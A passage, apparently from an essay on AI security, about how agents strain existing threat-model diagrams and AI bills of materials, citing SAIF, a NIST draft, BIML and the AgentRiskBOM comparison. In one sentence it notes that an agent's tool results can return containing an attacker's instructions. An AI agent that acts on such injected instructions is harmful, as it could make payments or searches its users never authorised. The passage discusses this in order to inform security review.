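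Agents are changing these maps again. In October 2025, Google announced a version of SAIF with a separate map for agents, and NIST's November 2026 draft concentrates on agents. BIML's drawing ends with outputs, but an agent's output may be a payment or a database search, and the result comes back as a new input, possibly containing an attacker's instructions. A reviewer would have to add the agent's tools as a component, with arrows to and from it.

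Ingredients lists have the same gap. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compares four kinds of list on 16 features, including tool permissions, approval steps and how much an agent can do alone. The usual list for software covers 1 of the 16, two existing lists for AI cover 1.5 and 2, and the paper's own format covers 14. The low scores are more informative than the high one, which proves little because the same researchers chose the features. For example, if the insurer allowed its assistant to pay claims of up to $500 without approval, a list of its models, datasets and code libraries could stay the same.
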